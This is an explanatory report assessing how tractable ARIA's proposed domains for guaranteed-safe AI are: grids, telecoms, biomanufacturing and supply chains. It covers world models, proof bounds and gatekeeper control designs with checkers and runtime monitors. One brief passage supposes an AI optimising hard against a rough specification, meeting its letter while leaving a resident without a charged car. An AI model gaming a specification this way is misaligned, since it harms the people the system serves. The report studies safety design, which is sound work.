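# How tractable are the first domains proposed for guaranteed-safe AI?

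## The domains proposed first and the guarantee they were meant to carry

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to prove that an AI system's behaviour will stay within stated bounds, or to prove a limit on the probability that it won't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the common framework. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of speculative research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was the paper's lead author, David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad. He and ARIA named domains where such guarantees might first prove useful, including electricity grids, mobile phone networks, medicine production and supply chains. These domains look promising because engineers already model them mathematically and mistakes in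 them are expensive. Whether they are as promising as they look depends a good deal on what the guarantee covers.

### A guarantee relative to a model

Most developers check an AI system by testing it, including through red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues object that a test that finds no failures shows little about the inputs nobody tried. Test statistics also depend on the conditions of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only on roads like the ones it drove on. That figure may no longer apply once other motorists get used to the car and drive more aggressively around it.

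Their alternative needs three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how a system and its surroundings can behave. A *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces or checks evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose an AI decides which electric-car chargers may run on a street of ten houses. Each house has a 7-kilowatt charger, and one transformer rated at 100 kilowatts supplies the whole street. The specification is that the load never exceeds 100 kilowatts. The world model has to cover everything that affects the load: the chargers, the other appliances in the houses, and the way the chargers respond to the AI's commands. The verifier has to show that no sequence of the AI's decisions can take the modelled load over the limit. Without a world model, it could check only the AI's outputs,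 for instance that the AI never switches on more than eight chargers. It could not check whether the transformer would be overloaded, which is what the residents care about.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the evidence they provide, on eleven levels from no quantitative guarantee at level 0 to a proof short enough for people to read and check at level 10. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning the true probability of a violation is no higher than the stated figure, which may be zero. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

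Two parts of their definition matter most for infrastructure. The guarantee holds with respect to the world model, and the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. A power transformer can still burn out despite a correct proof if something outside the model adds load.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, built a deployment method around these components called a *gatekeeper*, which lets an AI's output take effect only if it passes the safety check. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would work with human experts to write the world model and the specification. They would then search for proofs and produce certificates that a much simpler program can check, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. A training loop would turn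 a frontier model into a controller that is easy to verify. If verification of that controller failed, a backup controller with lower performance and stronger guarantees would take over.

### Sound over-approximation

The framework accepts a *sound over-approximation*, a model that includes every behaviour the real system can have and possibly others, so nobody has to predict when ten households will boil their kettles. For the street, a modeller could assume that the other appliances in each house draw anything between 0 and 4 kilowatts, in any combination and changing at any moment, and that each running charger draws up to 7. If the AI may never run more than eight chargers at once, the worst case is 8 × 7 + 10 × 4 = 96 kilowatts, which is under the limit. This one-line proof covers every evening on which those ranges hold.

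The guarantee makes the AI cautious. With a 90-kilowatt transformer, the same proof would fail and the AI would have to stop at seven chargers (89 kilowatts), even if the real load with eight hardly ever passed 70. The model can also become wrong without any change to the AI. If one household swaps its charger for a 22-kilowatt one, the load with eight chargers running can reach 7 × 7 + 22 + 40 = 111 kilowatts. The proof is still mathematically valid, but its assumptions no longer match the street.

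Dalrymple and colleagues formalize this as "sound abstraction". Let *f* be the dynamics of the real system on its detailed states, *g* the dynamics of the simpler model, and *a* the relation that matches each detailed state with its simplified descriptions. The condition is *f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*, read from left to right. Any result of letting the real system take a step and then simplifying must also be a result the model allows when the state is simplified first and the model then takes a step. According to the list of funded projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's theory teams are attempting this on a larger scale, by soundly over-approximating a wide range of application domains.

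Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. They propose instead to give each person a set of possible behaviours, as they do for objects such as kettles, and to require the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set. This works well when the set is small enough for a safe controller to exist, but if it has to include everything a person might do, there may be no such controller and so no guarantee to prove. They partly concede this, writing that a system can combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of social phenomena, for which the same rigour is out of reach.

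The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The second argument has little force for a grid or a factory, where a clumsy controller can do great damage without understanding anything. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is an advantage, but the assumptions can still be false.

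A small calculation in the paper shows how much model error matters. If a model is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then one should believe that the system will satisfy the specification with probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a *p* of one in 10,000 and one step per hour, the assured probability falls to about 42% over a year of 8,760 hours, even if the proof has no errors. The real probability could be much higher, since this is only a lower limit, but a better guarantee would need a better model or more evidence about the model.

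### The domains ARIA put forward

ARIA chose domains based on what it wanted to demonstrate. Dalrymple expected sceptics to argue that nobody would use provably safe AI because ordinary AI would be cheaper and good enough. He therefore wanted a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where AI could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, and where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His early examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials, and allocating 5G radio beams and channels. His conditions for a suitable domain included settled science and an existing controller for comparison.

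A successful demonstration on the grid or a supply chain would be useful in itself, but it was also meant to help persuade governments and companies that the most powerful AI should run only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, players could rationally cooperate on this if the research took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

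ARIA's funding call for applications, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), followed in August and added chemical and other industrial processes, water systems, railway signals, and the tuning of bioreactors, the vessels in which living cells produce vaccines and drugs. ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first phase of interviews, hand-written models and test problems. A second phase, for which the call gives both £8.4 million and £8.2 million, would fund two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. The stretch goal was to have an operator using such a system in practice by 2028.

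ARIA left verified software out of that call, although it considered software highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper. The agency's mission is to change perceptions of what is possible, and it said the AI community already regarded verified software as possible and valuable. It chose the physical domains because it thought they were feasible enough to attempt and hard enough that success would change perceptions, rather than because they were the easiest targets.

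The fullest public case for any one domain is for electricity grids. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) opens with the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, to which it attributes at least eight deaths, and the substation fire that had closed Heathrow Airport for a day some weeks earlier. To guard against failures, grid operators currently keep backup plants running at partial load and hold coal or gas plants online even when renewable power is plentiful, because they can't tell in detail how close the grid is to failing. Dalrymple put Britain's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. An AI that continuously monitored weather, demand and equipment could reduce this spare capacity and respond to trouble within milliseconds.

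He did not want to rely on testing for such a system, because the dangerous cases are combinations that no tester thinks of, such as a transformer overheating in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Engineers would turn requirements like a minimum voltage, or a minimum number of minutes of backup power, into equations. The AI would have to prove that its actions meet these requirements, and a separate proof-checker would have to accept the proof before deployment. After deployment, a *runtime monitor* would check whether observations still fit the world model.

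The argument for wanting a guarantee is more persuasive than the argument that one is within reach. Spanish authorities were still investigating the blackout when Dalrymple wrote, so it was evidence that grids can fail badly, but not that a verified controller would have prevented this failure. He also described the proof as covering "all possible operating conditions", but then restricted it to deployments consistent with the mathematical model. One of his examples of an unforeseen disaster is a cyberattack that makes several substations fail together, which the guarantee would cover only if someone had included the attack in the model.

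His comparison with nuclear power sets a demanding standard. He noted that nuclear systems often have to keep the chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. By the framework paper's arithmetic, a grid model with hourly steps would reach that limit through its own errors alone if its chance of being wrong were about 1 in 88 million per hour.

### Four candidate tasks

The proposed domains, such as telecommunications, are too broad to call tractable or intractable, so this report assesses one concrete candidate task for each, matched to a project that ARIA funded. It leaves out clinical trials because designing a study has little in common with running infrastructure.

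For power grids, the task is to balance supply and demand using many small devices. The University of Oxford team behind *SAGEflex*, a project that ran from February 2025 to May 2026, expected millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to join Britain's power system over the next decade. Together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. A central computer cannot dispatch them all because that would take too much computation and communication. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error to coordinate, scales better but has no safety guarantees. The team says this is why system operators and the firms that pool such devices have not adopted it. The team planned a graded set of test problems and a software platform that could later accept ARIA's gatekeeper.

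The telecommunications task is to save energy by putting radio cells to sleep. According to a profile from the University of Edinburgh's Bayes Centre, the company Net AI built synthetic network data and test environments with ARIA's backing, so that operators can try out energy-saving decisions before applying them to live networks. The radio access network, meaning the antennas and their equipment, uses 70 to 80% of a mobile network's energy. According to the same profile, Net AI's tools typically save 10 to 35% of that share, but the figure deserves some caution because the profile is favorable to the company. The decision to put a cell to sleep is easy to state precisely. According to Ericsson, which sells network equipment, a coverage cell stays on and monitors traffic, while overlapping cells that provide extra capacity sleep in quiet periods and wake when demand returns.

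In manufacturing, the task is to run a biopharmaceutical production process. The University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca have an ARIA-funded project that runs from January 2025 to November 2027, according to the university's *Safeguarded AI TA3* record. Dalrymple described the aim as a mathematical framework for simulating such processes. The project also focuses on formal safety specifications, according to an advertisement for one of its research posts that the job site Jobijoba reposted.

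Logistics is the most loosely defined of the four domains. The task is to make supply-chain decisions for medicines, such as which supplier to use, how to route a shipment and who gets scarce stock. The project is SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies during 2025. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes several possible systems and their safety criteria, which are of very different kinds. One for refrigerated shipments forbids delivery of any product that has failed a temperature check, which is easy to write as a formal rule. Another requires the system always to detect temperature breaches correctly, which depends on sensors as much as on the AI. A third requires redirected stock to serve overall business and patient needs, which someone must define before anyone can prove that the system meets them.

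| Domain | Candidate task | Funded project | What the specification has to rule out or bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Balance a grid with many small devices | SAGEflex, University of Oxford | Overloaded lines; voltage or frequency outside limits |
| Telecommunications | Switch radio cells to sleep | Net AI | Lost coverage or failed connections while cells sleep |
| Manufacturing | Run a biopharmaceutical production process | University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca | Process conditions that spoil a batch or make it unsafe |
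| Logistics | Choose suppliers, routes and stock allocations for medicines | SAILS, HASH | Spoiled deliveries; interruptions in critical supply |

### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

ARIA changed direction before any of these tasks reached the planned second phase. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team for the programme's £18 million machine-learning strand, which was meant to develop the AI capabilities the gatekeeper needed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Davidad explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive by default. He would probably not have selected any team.

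In the same interview, he said the programme was turning towards software and hardware because it has to make a difference sooner if AI is going to change society sooner, and feedback loops in information technology are much faster. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He also wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems as those systems take on longer research tasks.

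ARIA later announced in an update in *Safeguarded AI* that it would also change the applications strand, dropping the second-phase call for cyber-physical applications (those in which software controls physical processes) to concentrate on cybersecurity. First-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. ARIA again cited the pace of AI progress, adding that this progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI, usable for good or harm, might not become openly available. The original demonstration was supposed to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. Such deployment protects people less if dangerous systems are openly available anyway, and defending critical software becomes more urgent.

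Nora Ammann, who succeeded davidad as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she attributed it to two developments. AI had advanced faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into mathematical tools. Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had also become less likely, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. Energy, telecommunications, supply chains and industrial processes remain targets for when the tools mature, and she left open whether ARIA would issue another applications call in 2027. The programme ends that December, so a new call would give the winners a year at most.

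Work on the physical domains has continued at a smaller scale. The Birmingham project has funding until late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026), HASH's chief executive, wrote that the company was looking for more industrial partners in supply chains and manufacturing.

ARIA's stated reasons for the pivot were the speed of AI progress, the politics of a common deployment standard and the time it takes to get results. It did not say that grids and factories had proved too hard. Its remark about feedback comes closest to a judgement on the domains, since it implies that physical systems are slower to learn from, but slow feedback does not make a proof impossible. Under the 2024 call, the second-phase decision depended on what the first-phase teams produced, but ARIA's stated reasons for cancelling that phase do not mention their results. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence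 about tractability in either direction. It also removed the stage at which two to four teams would have tried to turn their models into products that an operator could use.

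## What makes a domain tractable, and how the scores are given

Because the second phase was cancelled, people have to judge ARIA's domains against criteria. ARIA's 2024 call listed seven criteria, and an area suitable for an early demonstration was likely to meet all of them. Three mainly concern how valuable a guarantee would be, and none covers attackers or other people who can change the outcome.

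### ARIA's seven criteria

*Known in principle* and *predictable in principle* bear most directly on whether a guarantee is possible. A domain is known in principle if its main difficulties don't come from unsolved science or from things nobody can measure in enough detail. ARIA preferred domains that are difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts" and accepted slow computation as a less attractive alternative. A domain is predictable in principle if small errors in the starting measurements don't ruin the forecast. ARIA can't have been very strict about this, since it was also exploring weather prediction, the textbook example of this problem.

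*Absence of bias* affects feasibility too, because a biased model misdescribes the system. A team needed unbiased data, reason to think that language models would not introduce bias, or a plan to deal with it. Dalrymple noted in his thesis that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, which can hide bias when the subject is crime or social outcomes. Such bias could matter a lot in choosing which hospital gets a scarce drug, though it hardly matters in modelling the temperature of an electrical transformer.

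*Scalability* is partly about feasibility. The domain should offer the same kind of problem at increasing sizes. Dalrymple described five levels: almost trivial, solvable by hand but tricky, routine for existing methods, at the limit of current practice, and big enough to be a breakthrough. By working through them, a team finds out whether its proofs still work at full size. The levels also give toolmakers convenient test problems, though these are of no use to an operator.

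The other three criteria mostly concern value. *Need for high trust* means that unreliability is what keeps AI out of the domain today. *Large-scale relevance* meant billions of pounds in total in the call, and hundreds of millions a year in both Dalrymple's revised thesis and its 2026 successor by Ammann. *Existing baseline* means that operators already have some way of running the system, perhaps a costly one, against which to measure the AI. (An existing controller might also serve as a backup, so this criterion helps feasibility a little.)

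The list was reasonable for choosing demonstrations, because a demonstration can run on a cooperative site with good sensors and no intruders. An operator has to work with the system as it is. Ammann's thesis is closer to the operator's situation. She dropped the list, and her measure of progress includes whether verified products survive "real-world change, integration, and adversarial pressure".

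### Adding up the proof and its assumptions

Suppose a team has proved that, while the model's assumptions hold, the probability of violating the specification in a given year is at most ε. This is the *proved bound*. The *assumption failure*, δ, is the probability that the assumptions do not hold throughout that year. Write V for a violation and A for the assumptions holding. Then:

P(V) = P(V | A) · P(A) + P(V | ¬A) · P(¬A)

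P(V) ≤ ε · 1 + 1 · δ = ε + δ

The first line splits violations into those that happen when the assumptions hold and those that happen when they don't. The second replaces the two unknown probabilities, P(A) and P(V | ¬A), with 1, their largest possible value.

Suppose a proof bounds the chance of a violation within a model at one in a million a year (ε), and the model's assumptions fail one year in a hundred. The overall bound is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. If another year of work makes ε a thousand times smaller, the overall bound falls only to 0.010000001. Even a proof that violations are impossible within the model would leave a bound of one in a hundred, because more proof effort on the same model can reduce only ε, which was already about one ten-thousandth of the total.

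The team could instead prove its result for a wider model, with assumptions that fail less often, but the system would usually perform worse. On the street of ten houses, a proof that holds even if any household switches to a 22-kilowatt charger must assume that every charger draws 22 kilowatts. With 40 of the 100 kilowatts reserved for other appliances, the AI can then run only two chargers at once instead of eight. The wider model lowers δ, but the residents would probably prefer their old system.

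The first line of the derivation comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which discusses scientific reports on possible catastrophes. The paper points out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. In its example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

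Their example also shows that ε + δ is an upper bound, and the real risk may be far lower. The bound there would be about one in a thousand, because every flawed argument is counted as a catastrophe. Assumptions about a grid or a factory will also often fail without causing harm. But to claim the lower figure, an operator would need evidence about what happens outside the model, where knowledge is likely to be worst.

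### Why δ is usually an estimate

Ord and colleagues calculate the probability that an argument is sound by multiplying the probabilities that its theory, its model and its calculations are each good enough. A machine-checked proof protects mainly against errors of calculation. These are common enough to be worth removing. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. However, a proof checker would not detect that a real sensor reports in different units from the ones in the model.

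For a transformer or a chemical reactor, the basic theory is rarely in doubt either, so most of δ comes from the model. Better AI provers will increase that share. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly concludes that the upper bound on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

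A team can sometimes prove that its assumptions hold as well. For example, it could fit each charger with a breaker that trips above 7 kilowatts, then derive the charger's limit from the breaker's design. But breakers occasionally stick, so the new proof needs an assumption about breakers. Ord and colleagues point out more generally that no argument can fully account for its own flaws, since this would take a further argument at a higher level. At some stage people have to measure something or use their judgement.

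Measuring how often assumptions fail takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that they fail less than once in a hundred years, an operator needs about 300 years of comparable operation without a failure, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. For less than once in a million years, it needs about three million years. The operator could watch 300 similar streets for one year instead of one street for 300 years, but only if the streets fail independently, and a single faulty software update could change every charger on all of them overnight.

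Where records are short, assessors use proxies. Ord and colleagues used retractions of published papers to estimate how often scientific arguments are badly flawed. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model that corrected for uneven scrutiny raised it by a factor of at least 16, to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They considered even this range a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

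*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) takes up a related concept from software engineering, Bev Littlewood's proposal that assessors estimate the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in operation. This probability connects a proof of correctness to the reliability figures needed for a whole system. In a presentation, Rushby asked his audience to imagine all the software that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same design problem. One can read δ in the same way, as the share of world models, built with similar care for similar systems, whose assumptions would fail within a year. The controllers ARIA had in mind have no track record yet, so any figure for them is partly a guess.

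### Apparent and actual tractability

*Apparent tractability* is how feasible a guarantee looks when one models only the core technical task. In practice, this means treating δ as zero and asking how small an ε one could prove. *Actual tractability* is how feasible the guarantee is once one counts everything that can affect whether the specification holds. It requires a small ε + δ and a controller that still does useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guarantee already requires this.

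The street has high apparent tractability, because its proof is one line of arithmetic. Its actual tractability depends on what the residents plug in.

Usefulness is the property most easily confused with tractability, because proposals have to explain why the work matters. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their example problems for guaranteed-safe AI an agent that designs geoengineering schemes and verifiably stabilises the climate without harming ecosystems. It would come near the top of any ranking by benefit. They count a computer that nobody can log into without the correct credentials among the low-hanging fruit. It would rank far lower by benefit, but a team could start proving things about it now.

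Computational complexity is also a poor guide to tractability. Choosing which of 10,000 chargers of different sizes to run, so as to use as much of a fixed supply as possible, is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. This means that every known method that solves all cases can become impractically slow as the problem grows. That doesn't rule out a guarantee, because a safe plan doesn't have to be the best plan, and checking that a plan stays under the limit only takes adding up the loads. Algorithms for such hard problems are practical only with good heuristics, and Dalrymple's thesis suggested using neural networks to guide them. The ten-house street needs only trivial computation, but its guarantee is fragile.

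AI may already run in a domain because the stakes are low, so its use there doesn't show that a guarantee would be easy to prove. A company may let software plan its delivery rounds without any guarantee because a late parcel does little harm. Proving that no parcel will ever be late would be very hard, because the proof would need limits on traffic, drivers and customers who aren't at home. Stakes do determine how small the bound has to be. A bound of one in a hundred a year would be excellent for parcels, but it is a hundred times too high for the nuclear standard of 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues similarly say of their own method that an extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the risk is a billion deaths, but not when it is a house fire.

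### Seven criteria for scoring

Each candidate task gets a score from 0 to 3 on seven criteria. Broadly, a 0 means there is no known way to meet the criterion, and a 1 means the task meets it only under assumptions that ordinary operation can break. A 2 means the task meets it within stated limits supported by evidence, and a 3 means the task meets it across everything the task is likely to involve. The scores are judgements, so two competent engineers could differ by a point.

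| Criterion | Test question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and predictable dynamics | Can engineers describe how the system responds, with errors that stay bounded for as long as the guarantee lasts? | The science is disputed, or errors outgrow any useful limit | Models are good on average, with no limit on their error | Errors have known limits in stated conditions | Errors have known limits in all conditions the task can meet |
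| Observable state | Can the controller find out in time every quantity it needs to meet the specification? | Nobody can measure some key quantities | Some are rough estimates or arrive late | Known error limits, with occasional gaps | Direct, timely measurements with known error limits |
| Closed boundary | Is every party able to change the outcome in the model, with bounded behaviour? | Unknown parties, or parties without limits, can change the outcome | The parties are known, but little limits what they do | Rules, contracts or long records support the limits | Physical or technical barriers enforce the limits |
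| Statable specification | Can the people responsible write down mathematically which outcomes are acceptable? | They disagree on what is acceptable | They can write only a rough proxy | They can write down the main harms, but not every trade-off | They can write a complete statement |
| Checkable proof | Can a verifier produce and check the evidence at real size and in time? | No method works, even on small cases | Methods work on small cases | Methods work at real size with simplifications or long delays | Methods work at real size and operating speed |
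| Trusted signals | Are measurements and commands authentic and unaltered? | Outsiders can alter them with little effort | There is some protection, but one compromised device can cause a violation | Strong protection, and the specification survives a stated number of compromised devices | The specification survives any false signal an attacker could plausibly send |
| Safe fallback | Is there a known safe state or backup controller to switch to in time? | None exists | One exists, but it may be too slow or do comparable harm | It works in time for most failures | It works in time from every state the AI may enter |

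ARIA included measurement under "known in principle", but it needs its own score because the laws that govern a system can be settled while the operator does not know the system's current state. Limits on people's combined behavior are enough for a closed boundary, for instance where many independent choices average out, so no one has to predict each person.

ARIA's list has no criterion for trusted signals, although ARIA later quoted davidad as saying that power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires. The fallback also matters, because switching the AI off can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving.

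Of these criteria, dynamics, observable state, closed boundary and trusted signals mostly determine δ, and checkable proof determines ε. A safe fallback reduces the chance that a failed assumption leads to a violation. The bound does not account for flaws in the specification. If the street's specification limits the load but omits the nurse's need for a charged car by 5 a.m., the AI can leave her without one every night and still satisfy the specification.

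A rough specification becomes more dangerous when an AI optimises hard against it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also note that engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, a rule that a self-driving car must not hit anyone is easier to formalise than a definition of what its camera software should recognise as a person.

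The street shows how the scores work. It gets 3 for dynamics, since loads add up, and 3 each for observable state, specification and proof, assuming a good meter on the transformer. It also gets 3 for fallback if a relay can cut off all the chargers, which leaves a load of at most 40 kilowatts. But it gets only 1 for closed boundary, because a household can install a bigger charger without telling anyone. It also gets 1 for trusted signals, because an attacker could switch on a ninth charger while eight are running, and the load can then reach 9 × 7 + 40 = 103 kilowatts.

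### Why the lowest score comes first

The street's total is 17 out of 21, which is high for a guarantee that one hacked charger could break. Adding the scores assumes that strength in one place makes up for weakness in another, and for a guarantee it generally doesn't. For example, a better proof doesn't correct a false meter reading. A task with six 3s and a 0 would total 18, compared with 14 for a task with 2s throughout, even though only the second has any prospect of a guarantee. The numbers are also only ranks, so there is no reason to think the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3.

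If assumptions can fail in several ways, δ is at least the probability of the most likely failure and at most the sum of all their probabilities. With seven possible causes, the most likely of which occurs one year in a hundred, δ is between 1% and 7%, and removing the other six could not bring it below 1%. This is why the lowest score comes first, with the full profile beside it to show where the weakness is and whether it is the only one.

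ARIA followed similar reasoning when it required an application area to meet all its criteria. It was less strict with the teams applying for funding, whose proposals it expected to "spike" on some criteria and be weaker on others. That makes sense for a portfolio of research projects, where one success can make up for several failures.

Letting one weakness set a task's score would be too harsh if the score were permanent, but the score can rise if somebody limits the weakness or pays to remove it. On the street, two breakers in each house could hold the charger to 7 kilowatts and everything else to 4, which would raise the closed boundary score to 3. If the operator also authenticated its commands and had the AI run at most seven chargers, one hacked charger would bring the load to 96 kilowatts and the specification would still hold. The trusted signals score would then rise to 2, which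 would be the lowest score. But this would be a different task with its own drawbacks, including a charger that stands idle and residents who can no longer use the oven and the kettle together. A remedy should raise the score only when it is part of the task and someone has assessed its drawbacks.

A drawback of the rule is that one misjudged score can decide the result. An assessor who is too pessimistic about attackers, for example, would give a low score to almost any system with a network connection. The lowest score therefore needs the most evidence, and where the evidence could support either of two scores, the assessor should give both.

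## Power grids: what can be computed and proved

Electricity grids look ideal for a safety guarantee. Engineers have long known the equations that govern them, and the limits are numerical. Each line has a maximum current, each point in the network has a permitted voltage range, and the whole grid has to stay close to 50 or 60 hertz. Operators meter the main substations continuously, and researchers can practise on free simulators. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides five simulated tasks, from running a transmission network to powering a data centre. Training a controller through 20 million steps of simulated transmission operation took 515 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about three hours when the simulation ran on an ordinary processor.

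How much a team can prove depends on which version of the equations it uses, whether the proof covers one operating state or every demand that might occur, and whether it includes the seconds after a fault.

### The power-flow equations

The simplest grid is two points joined by a line without losses. The power that flows along it is

P = (V1·V2 / X) · sin θ

where V1 and V2 are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and θ is the angle by which the voltage wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. Engineers usually write such quantities "per unit" (pu), as multiples of a reference value, so that normal voltage is 1.

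With V1 = V2 = 1 and X = 0.5, the formula becomes P = 2 sin θ. When θ is 30 degrees, the line carries 1 unit of power. Since a sine never exceeds 1, the line can never carry more than 2 units.

Much planning software replaces sin θ with θ, measured in radians, and sets every voltage to 1. Engineers call this the DC approximation, although it models alternating current. It works well at small angles. At 30 degrees, it gives 1.05 units instead of 1. But it puts no upper limit on power, so for a plan to send 2.2 units, the DC model gives a solution with an angle of 1.1 radians, or about 63 degrees. The real line carries only 1.78 units at that angle and cannot carry 2.2 at any angle.

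Suppose a team proves on the DC model that a town can always draw 2.2 units. The proof is mathematically correct, but the real line cannot deliver that much, so the town will have a blackout. A limit on the line's temperature would not reveal the mistake if the line could tolerate the heat from 2.2 units. The DC model is not a sound over-approximation because it omits this failure to deliver.

A modeller can repair this by limiting the angle and adding a margin of error. Between 0 and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the true flow lies between 1.917θ and 2θ. Both bounds are linear, so the model stays easy to compute with and still covers every flow the real line can have in that range. It guarantees transfers of up to about 0.96 units, less than half the physical maximum. A wider angle limit would allow larger transfers but would need a wider margin.

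Voltage needs similar treatment. If it drops to 0.9 at both ends of the line, the most the line can carry falls from 2 units to 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 units. A model that fixes every voltage at 1 cannot represent this reduction.

### Finding a dispatch and checking one

In a full grid, lines meet at junctions called buses, and the power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it. Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand and stay within every limit.

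The DC version is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably at large sizes. The full AC version is much harder. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) gives the power at each bus as a quadratic function of the voltages, because power is voltage times current and the currents depend on the voltages. This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can reach a dispatch that no small change would improve and still miss a cheaper one.

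Quadratic equations are hard to solve in general because they can express yes-or-no choices. For example, x² = x is true only when x is 0 or 1. A fast method for every quadratic problem would therefore also solve NP-hard problems such as the knapsack problem. Grid operators face yes-or-no choices when they decide which plants to run. The transmission task of Pan and colleagues has 54 generators, which gives about 18 quadrillion on-off combinations for each half-hour. If every plant could only be off or at one fixed output, even finding a set that exactly matched demand would be NP-hard.

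As with the 10,000 chargers, a gatekeeper can avoid most of this difficulty because it only has to check an answer. If the AI submits its dispatch with the voltage it expects at every bus, the gatekeeper can multiply the voltages by a fixed matrix describing the network to get the currents. It then multiplies voltages by currents to get the power at each bus, and compares the results with demand and the limits. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a simpler checker that used the DC model of a 14-bus test grid and took a median of 0.18 milliseconds per command.

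Such a check relies on the figures in the model. When the real line ratings were 20% below the modelled ones, Rafy's checker accepted 30.09% of the unsafe commands. The check also shows only that an acceptable state exists, not that the grid will settle there. On the two-point line, angles of 30 and 150 degrees both deliver 1 unit, but the line can't keep operating at 150.

A verifier can prove something about many states at once by using a *convex relaxation*, a sound over-approximation that replaces the curved constraints with simpler ones so that a solver can search it completely. Every real state is also a relaxed state, so if no relaxed state overloads a line, no real state does. If the relaxed problem has no solution, no safe dispatch exists and the operator has to do something else, such as cut demand. The lowest cost in the relaxed problem is also a lower bound on the real cost, so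 the operator can calculate the most that a better dispatch could save.

The McCormick relaxation, which Giraud and colleagues use, does this for a product of two quantities. If each quantity is bounded between 0.9 and 1.1 and both equal 1, the relaxation allows their product to be anything from 0.99 to 1.01. With bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, it allows anything from 0.75 to 1.25. Making the ranges five times as wide therefore makes the error 25 times as large, so a proof about power is tight only if the voltages and currents are already confined to narrow ranges.

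### Neural networks with proved limits

Neural networks can propose a dispatch far faster than a conventional solver, but that dispatch can violate the grid's limits. On a 118-bus test grid, a controller that Pan and colleagues trained only to reduce operating costs violated line limits in 36% of evaluations. Adding penalties for violations cut this to 6% but raised the daily cost from £1.58 million to £3.50 million. When they then reduced the line ratings to 85% of their normal values, the violation rate rose to 16%. Penalties make violations rarer in the situations a controller meets in training, but they don't guarantee that it will stay within the limits in other situations.

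Neural network verification tries to prove a limit that holds for every input in a stated range. Giraud and colleagues trace the grid work back to a 2020 method by Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and others, who expressed the network as an optimisation problem and searched for the input that produced the worst violation. The networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The method gives each unit a yes-or-no variable, so the answer is exact, but the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

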